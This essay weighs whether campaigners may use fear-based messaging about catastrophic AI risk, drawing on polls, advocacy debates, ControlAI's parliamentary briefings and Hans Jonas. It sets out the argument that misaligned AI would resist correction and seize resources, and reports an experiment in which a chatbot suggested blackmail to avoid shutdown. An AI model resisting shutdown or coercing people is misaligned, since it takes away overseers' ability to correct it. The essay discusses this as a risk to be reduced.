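# Whether fear-based messaging about AI risk is justified when the public is not persuaded by the full argument

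## The argument for catastrophic AI risk and the ways people are left unpersuaded

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company executives and campaigners think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Their argument is long and partly technical, and most people see only its conclusion, in a headline. Those who want governments to act must decide how to address a public that may not accept the whole argument. They can explain their reasoning and accept that some listeners will not be persuaded. Or they can appeal to fear or to more familiar concerns, such as lost jobs or danger to children, and hope the resulting pressure produces rules that also reduce the larger danger. Other people would rather keep the public calm. Whether any of these approaches is justified depends on ethics, on how persuasion works, and on exactly what the public does not accept.

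An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The term "loss of control" on its own covers a much wider range of events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, places cases along two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). An AI program that runs uncontrolled in a company's network for an afternoon would count as a mild case, while an existential catastrophe is at the extreme of both axes. Someone who tells a pollster that they worry about losing control of AI may be thinking of a mild case or an existential catastrophe.

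### The full argument

The full argument is the chain of reasoning from AI progress to a serious chance of catastrophe, including its premises and uncertainties. Most versions share something like these five steps, each of which takes the earlier ones as given.

1. AI systems will come to outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion, computer hacking and the research that produces better AI. Lay readers can check the starting point by using a current system, but they must take the forecast largely on trust.
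2. Developers will fail to give such systems the aims they intend. Training rewards a system for good outputs. Nobody writes its aims into it line by line, and it can do well in training for reasons that later come apart from what its makers wanted. Lay readers must take this almost wholly on trust.
3. A capable system with the wrong aims will tend to resist correction and to acquire money, computing power and access, because nearly any aim is easier to reach with them and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off. Lay readers can follow the logic unaided, but whether real systems behave this way is a matter for specialists' tests.
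4. People will not stop it in time. Early signs will be ambiguous, businesses and governments will depend on the system, and rival companies and countries will fear falling behind. This is a judgement about institutions, and anyone who follows politics can form one.
5. The outcome will be extinction or a permanent loss of control, and not a costly accident from which humanity recovers. There is no precedent to consult, so lay readers have to rely on experts, who disagree.

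None of the five steps has to be certain. The chance of catastrophe by this route is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later one, given those before it. A reader who gives every step an 80% chance gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while one who gives every step a 50% chance gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The second reader would tell a pollster that AI will probably not wipe out humanity, but might still find a 3% chance of extinction intolerable. People could also cause a disaster by using powerful AI to build weapons or seize power, and this shorter route does not depend on the claims about wayward aims.

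Even a careful statement of the argument therefore relies on authority, most heavily for the forecast, the claim about training and the claim about the outcome. On those points, a lay reader is mostly judging whether to trust the speaker. This matters because the leaders of AI companies are among those issuing the warnings, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders.

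Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point to another reason people may doubt the forecast: exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. Someone with this bias will find it hard to believe that AI which improves AI could transform the world in a few years. There is good experimental evidence for the bias, even among educated people who know about it, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that its role in opinion about AI is so far an inference.

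### Four ways of being unpersuaded

A person may never have heard this argument, or may have heard it and rejected it. They may accept it but think other problems matter more, or accept it, consider the risk a high priority and still do nothing. A remedy for one of these four cases can be useless for another, though campaigners tend to describe them all as a failure to persuade.

Having heard of AI is very different from having heard the argument that it could cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports that 82% of respondents to a national poll had heard of or seen AI, but this figure doesn't measure how many had met the argument. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often polls on AI, came closer in 2024 when it asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction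 in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When the polling company YouGov had offered AI as one option on a list the year before, about 17% picked it. Rethink Priorities suggests that the difference may arise because the idea doesn't occur to people but seems plausible once somebody raises it, or because it occurs to them and they fear looking silly. Simply hearing the idea would help the first group, while the second needs to see respectable people say it aloud, so it is not obvious that either group needs to be frightened.

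The best evidence on outright rejection concerns a single sentence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In a first survey of Americans, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers then recruited a fresh sample of 1,101 American adults online, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One comment could fall under several headings. Set against the five steps, the reasons look like this:

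| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Part of the argument it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | None of the steps; a dispute about rank |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The outcome |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | The forecast, or how early to prepare |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Developers' power to set aims, or to intervene |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | None directly; a weighing of gains against risk |
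| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | The forecast, or the tendency to resist correction |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | The credibility of those who warn |
| AI has no body | 0.6% (two people) | The means of doing harm |

Some of these reasons have standard replies. Several respondents wrote that a program does only what its programmers tell it to do. The account of training in the second step contradicts this. One asked why nobody could switch the computer off. Other respondents had reasons that a short explanation would not overcome. One had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and noted that 39 years had passed. Another could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably.

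The "not yet" answers are perhaps the most revealing. Many people thought it was enough that today's AI could not cause extinction, and said nothing about how fast AI might improve or how long preparation might take. Rethink Priorities sensibly concludes that campaigners should explain why the work cannot wait, which they can do without claiming that disaster is close.

The study's sample was small and unweighted, so the shares do not represent the country. It dates from 2023, when the systems people had tried were far weaker, and the Siri answer in particular may be out of date. People's stated reasons may also be rationalisations. Someone who dislikes the idea for other reasons would still dislike it after a good reply to the objection they wrote down. Some respondents may also be right. A person who has heard the argument and found a step too weak has done what an honest speaker asks of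 an audience. Frightening that person might change their answer without addressing their objection, and this is the clearest case of fear replacing a reason.

The largest group in the table raised other priorities, without necessarily rejecting any part of the argument. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, or said that climate change was more pressing. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% raised other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones. Rethink Priorities notes that such people might still support action on AI. They disagree about salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Salience matters politically because, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue from research on policymaking, elites and institutions largely decide issues that the public ranks low, whatever the public would say if asked. Repeating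 the five steps does little to persuade someone who ranks AI ninth, but an argument about timing, or a link between AI and an issue they already rank first, might help.

Some people are already convinced of the risk but do nothing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups whose participants cared a great deal about AI and jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, and saw retraining as their own responsibility. The same is likely to happen with catastrophic risk, which is less familiar than unemployment and seems to leave individuals even less to do. These people lack efficacy, the belief that a recommended response would work and that they can carry it out. A petition with a plausible route to a law might give them that belief, but a more vivid description of the danger would not, and research on health campaigns gives some reason to think it could make things worse.

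### Opinion in late 2026

American pollsters returned to the subject repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after public warnings from the industry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Quinnipiac, which published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an Anadolu Agency report in The Express Tribune, says about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked about high risk. It found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any risk on its list. The figures were 73% for hacking of secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many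 jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality.

The 73% and the 33% are consistent, because a person who thinks extinction unlikely can still reasonably be concerned about it. Someone who accepted the full argument and arrived at 3% would have roughly that attitude. But concern does not show that people have accepted the argument. When a Quinnipiac University poll made respondents choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Only the second worry involves the steps about aims and resistance to correction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from mid-September, nonetheless reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

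It is much harder to say whether fear of losing control has grown or shrunk. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady, with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. They cite, among others, a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, the campaigning non-profit where Trippenbach and Scala work. In another account of the same survey, concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), supports neither account. It gives no figure for loss of control, and the 60% in it is the share of people worried about AI replacing human relationships. The fieldwork also took place only in June 2025, so any trend must come from a comparison with another poll.

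Such comparisons are unreliable because small changes in wording shift the answers considerably. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* found that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about AI dominating humans. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, from the same survey in the same week, found that 85% were concerned about losing human oversight. Neither the steady 60% nor the sharp fall is therefore reliable evidence.

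AI has probably become a more prominent public concern. In Seismic's mid-2025 survey, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. By June 2026, just over a third of more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's survey of American fears, conducted in the spring, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. These surveys asked different questions, so the size of the rise is unknown. The AI fears that rose in Chapman's survey are about politics and the economy, so concern about extinction may have grown little.

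More people support regulating AI than believe in any particular danger from it. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slows, while 9% were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the ABC poll, two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. By comparison, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called extinction a high risk.

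Most of this evidence is American, and American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a nine-country survey reported in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits.

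In the United States, ignorance and outright rejection of the argument now seem to be the smaller part of the problem. Large majorities are worried about AI and want rules for it. Fewer people think the worst outcome is likely, and polls about concern are weak evidence of what people would do or give up to reduce the risk. A campaigner who says in late 2026 that the public is unpersuaded and that only fear-based messaging is left has to explain which part of the public they mean and what fear would add.

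### Frightening content and the design to frighten

A true message can frighten people even if nobody designed it to. The 2023 statement is an example. It contains no victim, scenario or image. If it alarms a reader, the cause is the word "extinction", which is the claim itself. One can complain that the statement gives no reasons and relies on its signatories' standing, but it could not be made less frightening without removing its content.

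A fear-based message tries to change what people believe or do more through their fear than through the reasons it gives. Part of the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues propose fits this description. They discuss news stories about teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, and recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". They rely on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. They hope that public pressure will bring in safety testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Such a story is fear-based even if every word is true and a parent's fear is in proportion to the danger that the evidence supports. This is because the communicator chooses it for the strength of the reaction, expecting that reaction to rest partly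 on a mistake about how common such cases are.

Researchers use a related but broader term, fear appeal, for any message that describes a threat in order to change behaviour. The term carries no accusation, since a warning on a cigarette packet is a fear appeal whether or not it also gives good reasons. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or distorts a person's judgement, and it can be done without saying anything false. A noble lie is a falsehood told to the public by people who know it is false and think it serves the public good. A campaigner who sincerely overestimates the danger is mistaken but has not lied. A campaigner who believes the chance of disaster is 3% but says it is certain, in order to benefit the public, has told a noble lie. So has an official who expects catastrophe but, for the same reason, tells people there is nothing to worry about.

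People take four competing positions on how to talk about AI risk. Advocates of plain statement think people who believe in the danger should say so openly and give their reasons, even if it frightens others. Advocates of indirect persuasion think campaigners may lead with emotion and with harms people already see or expect soon, because these move people to act and the resulting rules can also guard against catastrophe. Advocates of calm think alarm is itself harmful and that anyone addressing the public should try to limit it. Critics of the warnings say talk of extinction is itself a noble lie, or a sales pitch that makes AI companies' products look powerful.

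## The case for stating the danger plainly

Advocates of stating the danger plainly criticise their own allies. They say that many people who work on AI safety think the danger is severe but tell officials and the public something milder. If so, much of the public has heard only a weaker warning and has not rejected the full one. Turning to fear as a technique would then be premature, since most people who believe the danger is severe have not yet tried saying so.

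### Hidden beliefs and the charge of lying

In a late 2023 online essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe complained about a line of thought they kept meeting among safety researchers, investors and politicians. By this reasoning, it would be good to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but a stop is not feasible, so one should push for something that is. Admitting to wanting a stop would destroy the credibility needed for the more modest proposal, so one should say only what sounds reasonable, while taking care never to state a falsehood.

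In 2023 many people in AI safety were publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties further development to safety measures that tighten as its models grow more capable. Leahy and Gabe argue that an official who hears this praise, and nothing about stopping, will infer that the experts think development can safely continue. They say people told them many times that they were a minority and that most of the safety community disagreed with them about stopping.

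They conclude that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends. By this definition, a person can lie while saying only true things.

The last step is about coordination. Suppose twenty advisers privately want a stop. The first to say so looks like a crank beside nineteen moderates, and each adviser who stays quiet makes it riskier for the others to speak. If fifteen spoke at once, none of them would look odd. The Overton window is political strategists' term for the range of views people can voice without losing standing, and Leahy and Gabe tell colleagues who feel trapped in it that they collectively set it. They concede that honest speakers will lose influence at first. They propose that prominent research groups and funders announce together that there is a greater than 10% chance that everyone dies unless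 AGI progress stops, and that staff and leaders at AI companies who agree repeat it.

The coordination argument is the better half of the essay, and it would hold without the word "lying". But it assumes that many people privately hold the belief in question, and several replies deny this. One commenter roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35%. They thought it would fall to 25% if an American executive order paused the training of larger models, to 5% under a good regulator that enforced something like responsible scaling policies, and to 3% if countries jointly stopped all AI-related progress, including chip-making, for ten years or more. Someone with these views who campaigns for a regulator is not hiding a wish for a pause, because they think a regulator would do far more good than a pause ordered by an American president, and that an international pause is very hard to get.

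This is a fair answer to the charge about policy, but it doesn't answer the charge about risk. A person who believes in a 35% chance of doom and talks to officials only about sensible oversight is still leaving out that belief. The commenter seems to agree, and wrote that people and organisations should state their views on the risk clearly. Other commenters noted that the heads of the leading AI companies had by then signed the 2023 extinction statement, so they had already publicly acknowledged the danger, even if not the need for a stop.

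A second group of replies disputes calling such silence a lie. A reader of the Leahy and Gabe essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that most people would call it misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that the essay makes its case by redefining lying. The same reader gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. This isn't dishonest unless the campaigner conceals the preference for $20 elsewhere. Another commenter invoked Paul Grice, the philosopher who studied what listeners assume a cooperative speaker will mention. Not telling an acquaintance that you take iron supplements leaves them with a false belief, but they had no reason to expect the information. Grice's point suggests a better definition than the essay's, which is that silence deceives when the listener would expect the speaker to mention the thing.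 A legislator who consults an expert on the dangers of AI surely expects to hear about the one that worries the expert most.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an expert is being evasive about the danger, as a 2023 Senate hearing shows. Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, what risk AGI poses and how likely it is to matter soon. Matheny replied that he did not know, that the question was really difficult, and that regulators could in any case require third-party tests and track where large amounts of computing power go. One commenter believed Matheny was privately more worried and took the answer as evidence that experts stay evasive even when asked directly. Another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Nobody else can verify what Matheny believed. A person can be very worried and sincerely not know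 the odds, but someone in that position can say both.

### Working with governments

The most practical defence of selective emphasis comes from people who deal with officials. One commenter on the essay describes advocates who promote regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons. They think that danger is real, but they worry more about AI taking over, which they leave out because it sounds wild. They also fear that clumsy newcomers will "poison the well" by bringing a proposal to a congressional office and looking foolish, because the staff will remember the proposal as foolish when a serious group brings it back six months later.

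OliviaJ gives a more sympathetic account in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published dialogue with habryka. She once shared Leahy and Gabe's view but softened after moving to Washington. She says that AI takeover takes a long time to explain and is many steps removed from the policy under discussion. She is often tempted to mention her main worry briefly, then move to something true that is closer to what the listener already believes, such as misuse by terrorists. She had heard second-hand of at least one person whom a congressional office took less seriously after they raised existential risk. This is weak evidence, and she says it did not change her mind much.

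OliviaJ also thinks officials can be misled without being lied to. They hear that AI has great potential and great risks and that policy must balance innovation with safety. Each statement may be true, but together they don't sound like the words of someone who thinks everyone might die, and an official who takes the speaker's tone as a guide will prepare for an ordinary problem. habryka, her partner in the dialogue, accepts that explaining takes time and is often not worth it, but he objects to active concealment, such as when people ask friends not to mention their beliefs or connections. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* he predicts a harsh reaction if the public discovers that a close-knit group gained influence in government while hiding its beliefs.

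These positions are closer than they seem. An adviser with ten minutes can reasonably spend them on bioweapons, provided the adviser has stated the larger worry on the record and answers direct questions directly. Leahy and Gabe's complaint applies fully to an adviser who does neither.

### Confidence as a cue

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about extinction from AI for many years. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who do speak up often weaken their message by sounding ashamed. Listeners pick up on the speaker's embarrassment and come to share it, but they are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest remark from the other guests was that future AI might help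 Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks timid proposals arouse suspicion. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who helped draft it concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians didn't see it as a bill about extinction, because people who feared extinction would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that each of them took the episode as support for what they already thought.

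His best evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised it in private. Blunt content evidently does not put off every serious reader. But nobody sent a more timid version to a similar group, so the result is weak evidence that confidence made the difference.

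If listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, a confident speaker can persuade them of a false claim just as easily as a true one. A confident tone can also make a shaky estimate sound like settled knowledge, which matters a great deal when informed people's estimates run from a few per cent to more than 90%. Soares anticipates part of this objection, saying that by cowardice he means timid content, not a timid tone, and granting that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. García Martínez is warier still in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). She briefs politicians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and thinks that speakers earn politicians' trust through competence rather than by just sounding sure.

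Soares's advice to speak without embarrassment is sound if speakers apply it to the right belief. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% and someone who puts it at 90% can both say firmly that it is reckless to race to build machines nobody knows how to control, but only the second can honestly say that everyone will die. The first should still state their doubt, because it is part of what they believe.

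### Shortening the argument honestly

Candour is of limited use if listeners lose track of the argument partway through. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that mass outreach could overcome this problem. Kross (2024), in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, quotes his worry that the best it could achieve was a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs that implies that AGI is risky". For example, people might support a slowdown because they falsely believed that chatbots had turned evil, which would still help campaigners.

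Kross accepts that most outreach would go wrong in roughly this way, but thinks an appeal to ordinary caution could avoid the problem. People don't need technical knowledge to be alarmed that AI companies are trying to build something smarter than them. Leading experts disagree about the danger, but an unnecessary slowdown would do less harm than the extinction that could follow if the optimists are wrong. Someone who cannot judge the dispute can still reasonably say that the work should stop until somebody understands it. Kross has in mind people who are disengaged from politics and already feel they know too little to vote.

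The listener has to accept less for this reasoning than for the full argument. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead ends in catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk that waiting would remove, *C* the harm from the catastrophe and *D* the harm from the delay. Waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *C* is greater than *D*. Because *C* is so large, the listener need not decide whether *p* is 3% or 30%, but does have to believe that it isn't negligible and that waiting would help. Even people who are worried about AI disagree about the second point. The commenter who put doom at 35% thought an American pause on larger models would remove less than a third of the risk. A speaker who thinks the risk is large should not argue that even a tiny chance would matter, because that understates the speaker's belief and people often hear the same argument from cranks and salesmen.

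Rana Dexsin, replying to Kross, thought that part of the audience was already out of reach. In Dexsin's less technical circles, people immediately stop listening to anyone who suggests that AI might exceed human intelligence, because they regard the technology as theft and the talk of extinction as hype. Kross answered that the message was for people who had not yet formed such views, and Dexsin accepted this. Still, a short message depends on some initial trust in the speaker, and the shorter it is, the more trust it needs.

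Expert testimony can supply some of that trust. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, compares two ways to open a briefing. If she says that AI poses an extinction risk, the politician asks how, and she lacks the standing to make the case alone. If she instead quotes the 2023 extinction statement and hands over its list of signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, the politician wants to know what worries them. If someone objects that company heads exaggerate to attract investment, she mentions Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. The wider public especially needs to hear this reply, because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. Messages that cite the statement should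 not claim more than it supports, since it gives no figure for the risk and other experts disagree with its signatories.

Analogies can support the case where testimony cannot. García Martínez points out that engineers must show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, and that drug companies and aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before the public uses their products. Anyone who rejects the same rule for AI must explain why AI is less dangerous or why the existing rules are too strict. The comparison is honest, but it supports only a demand for proof of safety, because a bridge collapse does not threaten humanity. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, uses a precedent closer in scale. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating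 that this was extremely unlikely, but the AI scientists now giving warnings have no such calculation.

A speaker can also leave out the claims about AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, an online essay, suggests telling people what the AI companies themselves say they are building, arguing that nobody wants a few firms to have godlike power. This is honest if the speaker shares that worry, and it draws attention to the more direct route to disaster, in which people misuse the technology.

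A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might combine these elements as follows:

> Several companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody writes these systems' aims line by line, and the engineers do not fully understand how the systems work. Some of the most respected scientists in the field say this could end in human extinction. Others think that very unlikely. My guess is about one in ten, and I can't prove it. We make companies show that a new drug or aircraft is safe before they sell it, and I think we should ask the same of companies building this kind of AI. That would delay some of AI's benefits, and it would work well only if other countries joined in. I can take you through the longer argument if you want it.

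The message may well frighten people. Leaving out the sceptical experts, the admission of doubt and the costs would frighten them more, but the speaker would then be overstating their own belief. A listener who accepts the message accepts that informed people disagree about a grave danger and that the burden of proof lies with the builders, not all five steps of the full argument. The speaker would give an expert the same two reasons. Shah's worry about delusion does not apply to this listener.

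### ControlAI's briefings in the British parliament

ControlAI has made the best-documented attempt to put this approach into practice. Andrea writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's staff tell lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". They ask each politician to publicly support a statement that opens by citing the 2023 extinction statement. It goes on to say that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the United Kingdom should bring in the binding regulation it has promised.

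Parliamentary staff and MPs who saw ControlAI's draft statement said nobody would sign anything that contained the word "extinction", but by mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, and one in three had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and the statement had over 100 supporters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later comparison with eight other British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 supporters on 5 May 2026 and puts the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who had not backed the campaign before their meeting. Both writers disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters that July.

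García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. She answered such doubts with comparisons and memorable phrases, such as "grown, not built", because a politician who signs must be able to defend the decision in their own words. She also learned to suggest actions politicians could take. One parliamentarian had interrupted her halfway through to say that they could go home very aware and still not know what to do.

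The results count against the belief that talk of extinction automatically discredits the speaker. They do not show that bluntness works better than a milder message, because ControlAI did not try one on a comparable group. The politicians had also agreed to a meeting, and on lgonza's figures the signatories made up about 9% of all British parliamentarians. García Martínez reports that recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 signatures, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. The earlier names may therefore have influenced later signatories as much as the argument did.

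A politician who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could also sign the statement, because it reports what experts have said about extinction and asks for regulation. ControlAI wants more than that, and as its relations with parliamentarians deepened, it moved on to the case for prohibiting superintelligence. Because ControlAI says openly that it wants a prohibition, its approach is closer to the minimum-wage example than to what Leahy and Gabe call tactical moderation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

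The wider public is harder to persuade than politicians are. A parliamentarian gets about 45 minutes with one or two trained advisers, who answer each objection and what García Martínez calls "silly questions", while a voter gets a headline or a short video and cannot question it. Politicians are also used to acting on expert advice about subjects they have not mastered, and a list of Nobel laureates may impress them more than it impresses someone who distrusts experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) expresses doubt that protests about a future superintelligence, with carefully hedged demands, can attract more than a limited number of people.

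## The case for persuading people without the full argument

A candid account of AI risk can persuade a politician who has 45 minutes to hear it. Some campaigners doubt that anything similar can reach millions of voters, so they look for other ways to build public pressure. One proposal is to deliberately use fear of an AI catastrophe. Another is to lead with harms people already fear, such as losing their jobs or seeing their children hurt, in the hope that the resulting rules will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

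### The argument from stakes

The case for deliberately frightening people about catastrophe has four premises.

1. The stakes are very large. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.
2. Time is short. Rules have to be in place before the dangerous systems are, and patient public education could take decades.
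3. Most people never decide such matters by argument. Trippenbach and colleagues quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that lots of people "believe what their friends believe". They also cite research on elections, going back to the 1940s, in which opinion leaders within a community had the most influence on how people voted.
4. Opponents use emotion too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs (American political spending groups) with backing from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress.

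A campaigner who relies only on argument will lose to people who don't, and everyone will be worse off. So the campaigner is justified in using fear, and perhaps ought to use it.

The first premise supports fear-based messaging less than it seems to. Large stakes make it important to choose the most effective method, but they don't determine which method that is. Someone who thinks a slowdown would hand the world to a dictatorship, or delay cures for diseases that kill millions, could also use the premise to justify frightening the public into supporting faster development. Voters would then face two frightening campaigns and be no better able to choose between them. The second premise, that time is short, is a reason to prefer quick methods, but a campaign that loses the public's trust will also have little time to regain it.

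There is good evidence for the third premise, but the premise supports a different conclusion. A person who follows a knowledgeable friend is relying on testimony, which can be reasonable. If most people form opinions this way, campaigners should recruit people whom the audience trusts, and it is not clear why they should also frighten anyone. Some people also change their minds after hearing the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject tended to move furthest. But people who attend such a talk and already put the risk at 50% are not typical of the public. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become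 more confident. The paper treats this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs, but a frightening speech could also raise both people's estimates and their confidence.

Some video makers already use fear openly. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience of creators in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped. It described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He said he now makes stories about AI disaster because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". ControlAI, which also briefs lawmakers, has worked with creators on YouTube videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration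 drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. This is good evidence that such videos attract attention, but The Philadelphia Inquirer gives no figures for how many viewers came to believe anything new or acted on it.

### Hans Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended a more respectable use of fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He wrote about environmental damage and biotechnology, but his reasoning fits other powerful technologies. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that it starts from the problem that people can now do things that might ruin humanity's future, but cannot predict the results well enough to know whether they will. People recognise what they don't want sooner than they can define what they do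 want, so imagining a disaster can teach them what they value. Jonas called this the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery.

Jonas also concluded from it that when the stakes are this high and prediction is this poor, people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. This rule rests on the principle that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, or with what makes it human. Suppose an AI company promises to cure most diseases, a critic warns of extinction, and neither can show their forecast is reliable. Jonas would act on the warning, for much the same reason that Kross favours caution when experts disagree.

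Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on the fear of violent death, which people feel whether they like it or not. The fear Jonas wanted takes effort, because nobody feels the fate of distant generations in this way. He thought people had a duty to imagine that fate, and then a duty to let themselves be moved by what they imagined. He thought nuclear war required less of this effort, since ordinary fear was usually enough to make people avoid it.

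This is fear that people cultivate in themselves, knowing why they are doing it. A speaker could explain the method to an audience and invite them to try it. Jonas's argument gives much less support to someone who retitles a video to get a stronger reaction. Jonas also argued that an imagined disaster can reveal a moral principle even if it is only possible, because it serves as an illustration and not as a proof. Frightening stories tend to confuse what a disaster reveals about our principles with how likely it is. A film about an AI takeover could help viewers see that they care about humans remaining in charge, but it cannot show them that a takeover is likely. A campaigner who uses it for that purpose goes beyond what Jonas defended.

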